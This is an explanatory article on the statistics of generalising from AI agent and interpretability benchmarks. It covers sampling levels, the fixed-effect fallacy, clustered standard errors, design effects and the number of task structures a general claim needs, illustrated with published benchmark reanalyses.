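# How many tasks, scenarios and models a study needs before it can claim a general result about AI agents or model internals

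## What does a claim of generality require a study to sample?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a booking system. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together represent an ability, such as reasoning or code generation. A benchmark holds a finite set of tasks and the ability covers far more, so nearly every published result involves generalizing beyond the tasks that were tested. Whether that generalization is justified depends on what the researchers sampled.

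Suppose a team tests an agent on 200 tasks made from three templates. The agent has to move a passenger to another flight within the fare rules, repair a function that fails its test, or copy figures from an invoice into a spreadsheet. A script fills in names, dates, amounts and variable names to make 66 or 67 versions of each template. The team's paper reports a success rate of 90 per cent and adds that the agent "generalises across domains". The 200 tasks cover only three domains, so the sample size for that claim is three.

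### Five levels of sampling

The team made a choice at five levels, and at each one it took some members of a larger population.

| Level | What the team took | What more of the same would describe better |
|---|---|---|
| Run: one attempt by one system at one task | 1 per task | The agent's other possible attempts at these 200 tasks |
| Variant: an existing problem with new surface details | 66 or 67 per template | Other fillings of the same three templates |
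| Task structure: the underlying problem, with its goal, constraints, steps and information needed | 3 | Other problems in these fields |
| Domain: a field of activity that contains many task structures | 3 | Other fields of activity |
| Model instance: one trained model, with its own architecture, training data and random starting values | 1 | Other trained models |

A large sample at one level does not make up for a small one at another. If the team ran every task 100 times, it would have 20,000 runs and would know the agent's success rate on those 200 tasks almost exactly. Adding another 2,000 variants would establish how the agent copes with unusual surnames and large invoices. Neither step would teach the team anything new about a fourth template.

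Another weakness of the design is that each domain contains only one structure. If the agent does badly on the invoices, the team cannot tell whether it has trouble with spreadsheets in general or only with this one problem. To find out, the team needs at least two structures in some of the domains. Safety studies face the same difficulty. They often test an agent in "scenarios", concrete situations such as finding an embarrassing email about a manager, and ten such scenarios may all be variants of one structure.

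Interpretability studies, which look inside a trained model for the computations that produce its behaviour, also sample at these levels. Some look for a circuit, a small set of connected model components said to carry out a particular behaviour. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact, such as whether the input sentence is true, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Suppose a group finds a circuit in one small model using 1,000 sentences from one template. The sentences are variants of a single task structure, so the group has sampled one task structure and one model. A claim that "language models" do this kind of task with this circuit is about many task structures and many models, and the group can't estimate how much either vary from a sample of one.

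### The statistical terms

The standard error of an estimate, such as the 90 per cent success rate, is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value across repeated studies with fresh samples of the same size. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 86 to 94 per cent. If many teams computed intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.

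*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly assumes that the questions are drawn independently from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so a fresh sample would be another draw from that population. The 200 tasks are not independent draws, because they come in three families. For related questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which were about three times as large as ordinary ones on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

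Counting each task structure, rather than each task, as one observation can make the interval much wider. Suppose the agent passed all 67 flight tasks, all 67 repair tasks and 46 of the 66 invoice tasks, for the same total of 180. The three structures then score 100, 100 and 70 per cent, and the standard error of their mean is about 10 points. With only three observations, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval rises from 1.96 to 4.3, so the result is 90 per cent, give or take 43 points. Unlike the narrower interval from the same data, this one concerns other task structures. It is crude, because its upper end lies above 100 per cent and it treats the three structures as a random sample.

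In a comparison, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no true difference exists. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80 per cent. At that power and the 0.05 threshold, it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For two agents that each pass about 90 per cent of a separate, independent set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 3 percentage points and the minimum detectable effect is 8.4 points. If the true gap were 4 points, the study would detect it only about one time in four. All three quantities depend on the standard error, so they also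 omit any level of sampling that it omits.

### Nouns, verbs and the fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have long known about this problem. Coleman described it in 1964 with a thought experiment, which Herbert Clark took up in his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* and Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. One experimenter believes that people do better with nouns than with verbs at some task, such as spelling or typing. Another believes the opposite. Both are wrong, because there is no difference across English as a whole. The first picks some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants and finds a significant advantage for nouns. The second picks other words at random and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Neither has miscalculated, and each could get the same result again by testing new participants on the same words.

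A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that nouns and verbs take equally long to type overall, that average typing times vary from word to word with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 50 milliseconds, and that each experimenter uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The two lists will typically differ by about 16 milliseconds by chance, which is 50 × √(2/20). With enough participants, the standard error over people might fall to 2 milliseconds, and a test that accounts only for variation between people will then count any gap above about 4 milliseconds as significant. That test will find a difference between nouns and verbs around 80 per cent of the time, when it should do so 5 per cent of the time. Two experimenters who choose their words separately will find significant differences in opposite directions in roughly one case out of three. Recruiting more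 people increases the rate of false positives, because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the chance difference between the word lists.

In statistical terms, both experimenters treated a random effect as a fixed one. A factor is fixed when the researcher wants conclusions about only the levels in the study, or can safely assume that other levels would give the same result. It is random when the levels are a sample, other levels would give somewhat different results, and the conclusion is meant to cover those too. The right choice depends on what the study claims. *Statistical inferences*, a guide to the analysis of linguistic data, notes that researchers usually want to generalise beyond the speakers they studied. It contrasts this with semantic classes, where researchers are usually interested in the particular classes they chose and a wider population might make no sense. Individual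 words can be treated as fixed or random depending on the focus of the study, and so can benchmark tasks.

### From word lists to GPT-4

Ball and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, applied the fallacy to claims about what GPT-4 could do. They chose tasks with a single correct answer that a computer can check: counting items in a list, finding the maximum or the median of some numbers, sorting them, and long multiplication. They ran 500 trials per condition unless they stated otherwise, with a freshly generated list for each trial, and collected about 37,000 responses. Then they made changes that a person would hardly notice. In the counting task GPT-4 had to say how often the first of two words appeared in a list. The changes were a new pair of words ("airedale" and "aspidistra" for "mango" and "peach"), a 70/30 mix of the two words in place of an even one, and a rewording that put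 the list before the question. GPT-4 gave these percentages of correct counts:

| Items in list | Original | New word pair | 70/30 mix | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

For lists of 20 items, GPT-4 scored 48.2 per cent with one wording of the request and 76.2 per cent with another, a difference of 28 points. The usual formula gives each score a margin of error of about 4 points. A reader who saw only the first score and its margin would have a precise estimate for one wording but would not know how GPT-4 handled the same request in other words.

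The direction of the changes was also hard to predict. When Ball and colleagues attached a person's name to each number, accuracy at finding the median of 11 numbers rose from 68.4 to 89.6 per cent, while accuracy at sorting 11 numbers fell from about 95 to 52 per cent. GPT-4 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number correctly in 80 per cent of trials, but in 69 per cent when the two-digit number came first.

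The 70/30 mix is a less trivial change than the rewording. It makes the word to count turn up more often, and GPT-4 tended to undercount, so some of the drop on short lists may reflect a harder problem. The rewording is therefore cleaner evidence that trivial changes affect accuracy. Two wordings are enough to refute the assumption that wording makes no difference, but far too few to estimate how much accuracy varies across all possible wordings. For this reason, Ball and colleagues call the usual margin of error a lower bound and suggest generating many rewordings automatically to measure the variation it leaves out.

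The percentages are out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it, and the prompts did not ask it to reason step by step, which often helps. GPT-3.5 and two small open models showed the same pattern on the counting task, so the pattern was not limited to one model of that period. Researchers would need to run new tests to find out whether a current model is as sensitive to the order of a question and a list. The statistical argument applies to any model, whatever those tests show, because Ball and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to ignore a source of variation.

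Later work shows that the fallacy can exaggerate a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. In GSM-Symbolic, a well-known study of mathematical reasoning, Mirzadeh and colleagues used templates to make 50 variants of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems, found lower accuracy than on the original 100, and concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of those models. They modelled each template's baseline difficulty as a random effect, and redrew the set of templates 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on the particular 100 problems. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before correcting for testing 20 models at once. The researchers also found that the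 variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The other 12 models may still have done worse on the variants, since a hundred templates may be too few to detect a modest drop. But the reanalysis does undermine the impression of 25 separate confirmations. All 25 models answered the same problems, so anything odd about those problems, such as the larger numbers, could push many of the scores in the same direction. The models that Długosz and colleagues tested were also small (under 30 billion parameters) and no longer recent, so the results don't show how the leading systems of 2026 would do.

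Language-model researchers have also begun to use mixed models, which are statistical models with random effects, for a more practical reason. *DEPART* (2026) compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks and in 54 languages, so it has hundreds of pairings of model, benchmark and language to estimate. Treating each pairing as a fixed effect would overfit the data, so the analysis uses random effects, which pull the estimates for poorly measured pairings towards zero.

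### Two legitimate aims

A study can treat its tasks as fixed if its claim is only about those tasks. An example is a company that only wants to know whether a new version of its agent still passes its 200 regression tests. An uncertainty estimate computed for that purpose doesn't support a claim about tasks in general.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The best estimate of both may well be the same number, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark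 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Miller's formulas show where the extra width comes from. Suppose an evaluator has n independent tasks and runs each of them K times. Write x for the model's chance of success on a task, V for the variance of x from task to task, and W for the average variance between runs of the same task. For generalized accuracy the squared standard error is (V + W/K)/n. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are given, V drops out, and W/(nK) remains. In one of Miller's examples the chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. With 200 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are then:

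| Runs per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Enough repeated runs can bring the figures in the first column close to zero, but those in the second column will not fall below about 2.0 points. Both columns assume 200 independent tasks, so they understate the uncertainty for the team with three templates.

The sizes of the two parts differ a good deal between sets of tasks, even when the scores are similar. In NIST's example from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, the tested models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from question to question. More runs would therefore have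 helped more with the logic questions, while a different choice of questions could have changed the table score more.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles published up to 2024 from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 16.0 per cent of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

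How the tasks were chosen is just as relevant to a general claim. Of the benchmarks, 17.1 per cent used random sampling for at least part of the set, meaning that they defined a space of possible tasks and drew from it by chance. Another 12.3 per cent relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and 27.0 per cent did so in part. Synthetic examples made the benchmark larger in 47.5 per cent of cases. A synthetic example can be a new problem, but it can also repeat an existing one with different details, such as another flight to rebook, which raises the task count without adding a new structure.

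Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers for the review had moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the conference proceedings it covered do not include benchmarks that AI companies release themselves. But the 16.0 per cent includes every paper with any estimate of uncertainty, even if the estimate covers only variation between runs. The share of papers that allowed for their choice of task structures therefore cannot be higher and is probably a good deal lower.

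## When do two tasks count as separate evidence?

The team with three templates could easily count its task structures because a script made every task from a known template. Most benchmarks have no such record. Suppose one of them contains a flight task, where the agent must move a passenger from Tuesday to Thursday, and a clinic task, where it must move a patient's appointment. In the flight task, the agent finds the booking, searches for seats, reads the fare rules and changes the booking. In the clinic task, it finds the patient's record, searches for free slots, reads the clinic's rescheduling rules and changes the appointment. Researchers use several criteria to decide whether an agent that passes both has handled two kinds of problem or one kind twice, and they lead to different conclusions about this pair.

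### Five criteria, one pair of tasks

The easiest thing to check is where a task came from. By this test, two tasks are separate if they have different templates or different sources, such as text passages or code repositories. The flight task and the clinic task are separate if different people wrote them for different booking systems. But a shared origin can be hard to see. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, divided the templates of GSM-Symbolic into two sets with no template in common, intending to use one set to predict the spread of scores on the other. But GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder templates built from the same 100 school problems, and at least 28 of the roughly 35 original problems behind the first set were also behind templates in the second. Qiu had to divide the data again, this time by original problem. *AgentMercury* (2026), which describes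 a system for generating business environments for agents, reports a similar overlap. Only 17 per cent of the near-twin pairs among its tasks came from the same environment, and many of the others arose because different environments shared task templates.

Another option is to compare how an agent solves the tasks. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe each task by the ordered list of tools in a correct solution, and measure the distance between two tasks by the changes needed to turn one list into the other. At first they counted every change as 1, but this grouped tasks that differed in important ways. They then counted swapping one tool for another as 0.33 if the two do a similar job, and as 0.66 if both only read data or both write it. The flight task and the clinic task each need four tools, none of them shared. If every change counts as 1, the distance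 is 4, the largest possible for two lists of four. If each tool counts as similar to its counterpart, the distance is 1.3 and the tasks are closely related. The result therefore depends on which tools the researcher considers similar and, since many tasks have several solutions, on which one the researcher writes down.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on small agents they had trained to look up places, phone numbers and prices. When they kept the domain but reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, accuracy fell sharply. When they moved the same chain of steps (search, select, confirm) from address queries to medical registration, they reported a significant loss for the agent trained on worked examples but not for the one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that procedure often matters more than subject, and that two tasks can be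 alike for one agent but different for another. The agents all came from one model with 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Researchers can also compare tasks by the abilities they demand of an agent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides rubrics for rating how much of each ability a task needs. Two tasks with the same ratings would count as one kind. The flight task and the clinic task would probably get nearly the same ratings, except on knowledge of fares or medicine.

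Tasks that look very different can share demands too. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks that included no programming. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. They suggest that both kinds of work require an agent to break a goal into parts, combine scattered information, satisfy interacting constraints, and get early steps right because later ones depend on them. The experiment involved only one model and one training run, and it didn't isolate these demands, so the gain could also come from something broader, such as persistence. Even if their explanation is right, office work and code repair are still different problems.

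Domain labels put the flight task under travel and the clinic task under health care, but many tasks fit more than one domain. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps benchmark tasks to fields of work and places 77.1 per cent of examples in more than one domain. A label also shows only that a task is relevant to a field, so a simplified booking exercise can be labelled "travel" even if it leaves out most of what makes travel work difficult.

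Finally, researchers can compare results on two tasks to judge whether they are separate evidence. If many agents attempt both tasks and each agent either passes both or fails both, the second task has added little. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the average correlation between tasks to measure how homogeneous a benchmark is. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 8 models, each with two sets of agent software, on 54 benchmarks. A single factor of general capability explained most of the variation in scores. After they picked 12 benchmarks, every other benchmark ranked the 16 systems similarly to at least one of those 12, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Within a benchmark, the ranking from three well-chosen tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from the full set.

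These figures don't mean that three tasks are enough for a general claim. A correlation across agents reflects their relative performance, and a strong agent tends to beat a weak one at both booking flights and repairing code, although the two tasks have little in common. Two benchmarks can also rank agents identically even when the best agent scores 90 per cent on one and 20 per cent on the other. A low correlation is better evidence that tasks differ, provided it doesn't come from noisy single runs or from tasks that nearly every agent passes.

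| Criterion | Flight task and clinic task | When a researcher can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Template or source | Separate | Before testing, from records of how the tasks arose |
| Solution procedure | Closely related, if equivalent tools count as similar | Before testing, from a correct solution |
| Demands on the agent | Nearly the same | Before testing, from a rubric |
| Domain label | Separate | Before testing, from a classification |
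| Correlation across systems | Unknown | Only after several agents have attempted both |

### Zenon's demon and the hierarchy of domains

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* that tasks with different labels can be the same task. Under their "Domain-Generality Thesis", a model is domain-general if and only if it does well on a set of tasks that differ in structure. They apply the thesis to Centaur, a language model that predicts how people behave in 160 psychological experiments.

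They define a task by everything that governs the interaction between an agent and its environment: the instructions, the agent's goals and the procedure it uses. Then they imagine a demon, named after the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that can describe any task perfectly and say whether two descriptions are identical. Their example is the four-armed bandit, an experiment in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options with unknown payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible. Centaur receives a written account of the experiment so far and produces the most probable next piece of text, without trying to earn anything. The program adds that text to the account before the next step. Centaur does the same for every other experiment, and only the starting text differs. The demon therefore judges the two tasks identical in all 12,720 possible pairs of 160 experiments.

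The argument is a good reason not to count labels, but it goes too far as a rule for counting tasks. Every language model produces one piece of text after another, so the demon would also merge the flight task with code repair, and no language model could be general. The demon gets this result by treating the instructions as only starting text, even though the definition makes them part of the task. If it described goals and steps instead, it would find many different tasks.

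Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, found studies that all claimed "generalizability", although one had tested agents on moving objects around indoor spaces and another on travel, information and shopping websites. To make such claims more precise, they propose that researchers place each one in a hierarchy of domains and tasks, such as web, then travel, then ticket booking. The upper levels should come from an existing scheme, such as the official North American industry classification, so that researchers do not invent categories to suit their results.

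The hierarchy shows the scope of a claim, but not how many separate pieces of evidence lie within it. A study could use the same find, search, check and change routine in ten industries, and Orr and colleagues would rightly object. The two proposals therefore work best together. Researchers can use domain labels to state what the claim covers, then count the structures within each domain by goal, constraints, steps and information needed. The flight and clinic tasks would then belong to two domains but arguably share one structure. Tasks from one template should never count as separate structures. Correlations in earlier systems' results can then reveal groups that the researchers missed.

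### The design effect and the effective sample size

Tasks that share a structure are rarely exact copies, so a second one usually adds some evidence. How much depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total score variance that lies between structures. This ρ describes one system's scores, unlike the correlation across systems that Shi and colleagues used.

Suppose a benchmark has k structures with m tasks each, and the score on a task is μ + b + e. Here μ is the average over the target population, b is how much easier or harder the structure is than average, and e is whatever is peculiar to the individual task, including luck. If B is the variance of b between structures, E is the variance of e within structures, and T = B + E, then ρ = B/T.

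1. Averaging the m tasks in one structure reduces the variance of the individual part to E/m. It doesn't reduce B, because all m tasks share the same b. The structure's average has variance B + E/m.
2. Averaging k independently chosen structures divides this by k, so the overall mean has variance (B + E/m)/k.
3. Since B = ρT and E = (1 − ρ)T, the expression becomes (T/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
4. If all km tasks were independent, the variance would be just T/km. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and km divided by it is the effective sample size.

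Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which Qiu traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. If a study has 60 tasks, 15 from each of 4 structures, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so the tasks are equivalent to 60/8 = 7.5 independent ones. If ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.4 and the tasks are equivalent to 25 independent ones. The table also shows the two extreme values of ρ, the standard error for an agent that passes 70 per cent of the tasks, and the effect of doubling the number of variants.

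| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size, 60 tasks | Standard error, 60 tasks (points) | Effective sample size, 120 tasks from the same 4 structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 5.9 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 25 | 9.2 | 30.8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 22.9 | 4 |

At ρ = 0.5, the 60 additional variants together add about as much evidence as a quarter of one independent task. However many variants the team adds, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 8 here. If an agent's average success rate is 70 per cent, its success rate on a given structure typically differs from that average by 32 points when ρ = 0.5 and by 14 points when ρ = 0.1.

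Measured values of ρ vary widely. Qiu found about 0.74 for templates of mathematics problems and between 0.03 and 0.04 for software repositories. But even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. For nine pairs of models, the median ρ was 0.001, which still gives a design effect of nearly 2. For one pair, ρ was about 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between those two models came mostly from particular subjects. Fourteen groups are too few to estimate such values precisely, but the example shows that ρ can depend on which models researchers compare.

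A high ρ doesn't prove that a grouping has captured shared structure, either. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty and got a ρ of 0.40. Scores varied a great deal when the problems in each simulated test came from only 12 of the 35 groups, roughly as the formula predicted. The excess variation disappeared when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. The formula works for any grouping that explains some of the variance, including one that only separates easy problems from hard ones.

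### Clustered standard errors

The design effect is useful for planning, when a researcher has to supply a value for ρ. Once the scores are in, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends take the correlation from the data instead. If n tasks have scores s with mean s̄, and SE is the ordinary standard error, then

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where the sum runs over every i and every other task j in the same group. When an agent does better than average on both tasks in a pair, or worse than average on both, the product is positive and the standard error grows. When it does well on one and badly on the other, the product is negative. If tasks within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. Miller calls this a "sliding scale" between the two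 cases.

Suppose the agent in the 60-task example passes 15, 14, 9 and 4 tasks in the four structures, which have 15 tasks each. That is 42 in total, or 70 per cent. The ordinary standard error is 5.9 points. The clustered standard error is 14.6 points, and even that is too small, because the formula tends to underestimate the error when there are few groups.

Miller gives results for three benchmarks, computed with Anthropic models. The values in the last column below are approximate because they come from applying the design-effect formula in reverse with the average group size.

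| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in 10 languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |

DROP and RACE-H both attach several questions to a passage, but the shared passage matters far more in DROP. Ten translations of one mathematics problem were also not almost perfect copies for these models, as a reader might expect them to be. Researchers need judgement to group the tasks, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the tasks within a group are related.

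To compare two models on the same tasks, Miller applies the same method to the difference between their scores on each task. He also suggests that papers report the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Neither step helps if the tasks are grouped incorrectly, because the method assumes that different groups are independent.

### DiagnosticIQ: 5,180 questions from 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) started from 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as boilers, chillers and air handling units. Each rule gives the sensor conditions that signal a fault and lists the actions a technician should consider. A program broke each rule into the combinations of conditions that can trigger it and matched these with suitable and unsuitable actions, producing 6,690 multiple-choice questions. The uncertainty analysis covers the 5,180 questions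 that ask for the most relevant action, about 45 per rule.

The reported ρ averages 0.896 across 30 models when questions are grouped by rule. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the 5,180 questions provide about as much evidence as 130 independent ones. For a model that answers 75 per cent correctly, the 95 per cent interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.4 per cent of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 75.3 per cent. A rating based on head-to-head results, with intervals from resampling individual questions, put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead of GPT-5.4. But when De Silva and colleagues treated each rule as one observation, no two of the four closest models differed significantly. The top two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not differ significantly even in a test that treated every question as independent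 (p = 0.15, compared with 0.51 when each rule was one observation).

The reported ρ does not fit the other results, though. If it were near 0.9, a model would answer almost all the questions for a given rule correctly or almost all of them wrongly, but only 7.3 per cent of rule-model pairs had scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals directly from the rule averages. These were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, and they describe the factor of six as a looser bound. A factor of 3.2 implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The 0.896 figure may instead measure how reliably 45 questions establish a model's average on a rule, which would be about 0.9 if ρ were 0.2.

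Even an effective sample of 500 is less than a tenth of the number of questions. The comparison of models doesn't depend on that figure, because it uses the rule averages and needs no estimate of ρ. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 0.9 points when every rule had equal weight, and the test result implies that this gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With that much noise, the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.6 points or more, so the comparison does not show that the leading models are equally good.

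### Who decides, and when

The choice of groups can change an interval more than a lot of new data would. In the 60-task example, treating the four structures as four observations gives 70 per cent, give or take 54 points. Suppose the team sees this, notices that each template has three sub-versions of five tasks each, and decides to count 12 structures instead. If each template's passes are spread as evenly as possible among its sub-versions, the margin shrinks to about 20 points with no new runs. A critic who disliked the result could widen the margin just as easily by merging groups.

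This can happen without any dishonesty. People are more likely to treat handwriting as a separate problem after an agent fails on handwritten invoices than after it succeeds. Ritchie and colleagues derived their list of four agent capabilities by repeatedly comparing attempts at tasks where the trained model had succeeded and the original had failed. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but an independent test of it requires different attempts. Keren and colleagues revised their measure of similarity after it produced odd groups. They did so while choosing the tool sequences, before any agent had attempted the finished tasks, so the scores could not have influenced the choice.

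Researchers should say which population their claim covers, because only they know what they mean to assert. They shouldn't decide alone which tasks share a structure, because counting more structures makes their evidence look stronger. People who do the work, such as booking clerks or software engineers, can better judge whether two tasks require the same steps. Two such workers can label the tasks separately, without seeing any scores, and the researchers can publish the labels and the rate of agreement. Where the labellers disagree, the researchers can name a main grouping in advance and also report the result under the coarser grouping.

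Engineers had refined the rules in DiagnosticIQ over several years for use in real buildings, so they had no reason to draw the boundaries between rules in a way that would raise a language model's score. But the rules cover only 16 types of equipment, and 58 per cent of the questions concern air handling units. For a claim about industrial equipment in general, the relevant number of groups is closer to 16 than to 118.

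## How many task structures does each kind of general claim need?

Suppose a team gives its agent a planning tool and measures how much the tool changes the success rate on several task structures. The general conclusions the team could draw from the results need very different amounts of evidence. The table gives a minimum number of task structures for five of these conclusions, using the conventional 5 per cent error rate.

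| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool raises success rates by 10 points on average | 10 structures, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect |
| It helps in more structures than it harms | 5 structures, all improved |
| It helps in at least 3 of the 5 domains tested | The third-smallest of the five p-values is 0.0167 or less |
| It helps in at least 90 per cent of the structures that exist | 29 structures, all improved |
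| It makes the agent delete a user's files in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks | 299 independent tasks, no deletions |

Three structures, the number in the earlier example of flights, code repairs and invoices, are too few for any of these claims.

### The average effect

The first row assumes that the tool's effect varies between structures with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the effects are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points, the tool does harm in about one structure in six.

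With k structures and m tasks in each, the variance of the average is again (B + E/m)/k, but B and E now describe the tool's effect instead of the success rate. Unlimited tasks per structure would remove the E/m term and leave a variance of B/k. The 95 per cent interval would then extend t × √(B/k) to either side of the average. The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and is larger than 1.96 because the team must estimate the standard deviation from only k values.

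| Structures | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 5 |

Going from three structures to five halves the uncertainty, while going from ten to twenty reduces it by only 2.5 points. The multiplier is so large at three structures because a standard deviation estimated from three values is very imprecise. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points, the 95 per cent interval for the true one runs from about 5 to 63 with three structures and from about 7 to 18 with ten.

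These half-widths are a best case, and they all grow by about 40 per cent if each structure has so few tasks that its estimated effect has a standard error of 10 points. The size of the effect matters even more. Ten structures give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points, but it would take 34 structures to have the same chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points.

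### The usual direction

A team that cares more about whether a tool usually helps than about the size of the effect can use the sign test, which counts only how many structures improved. If the tool helped in exactly half of all structures, five randomly chosen structures would all improve with probability (1/2)⁵, or 0.031. Four out of four would have probability 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test needs at least five structures, and with five, all of them must improve.

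This test is one-sided, so it is appropriate only if the team committed beforehand to the claim that the tool helps. A team that would also have reported that the tool hurts performance has to double the p-value and needs six out of six.

A design with five or six structures has low power because a single exception makes it fail. With 20 structures, the two-sided test allows up to five exceptions. The table shows how often the test would succeed if the tool does help in most structures.

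| True share of structures where the tool helps | 5 of 5, one-sided | 6 of 6, two-sided | At least 15 of 20, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 12% | 42% |
| 80% | 33% | 26% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 53% | 99% |

Noise within each structure lowers these figures further. Suppose the tool adds 5 points in every structure, but the team measures each effect with a standard error of 5 points. Each structure then has an 84 per cent chance of showing an improvement, and the chance that all five do is only 42 per cent.

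The sign test also ignores how large the effects are. In the example where the average effect and the standard deviation are both 10 points, the t-based method has 80 per cent power with ten structures, and the sign test has 51 per cent. But the sign test doesn't require the effects to be normally distributed, which nobody can check with five values.

### Seven planning domains

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, looked for ways to predict how many steps a planning puzzle needs without solving it. Their seven domains include Blocksworld (stacking blocks) and Logistics (moving packages between cities by truck). They fitted a simple linear model to 28 features of each puzzle, such as the number of objects. They also trained a neural network, ARC, that looks up similar puzzles with known solution lengths.

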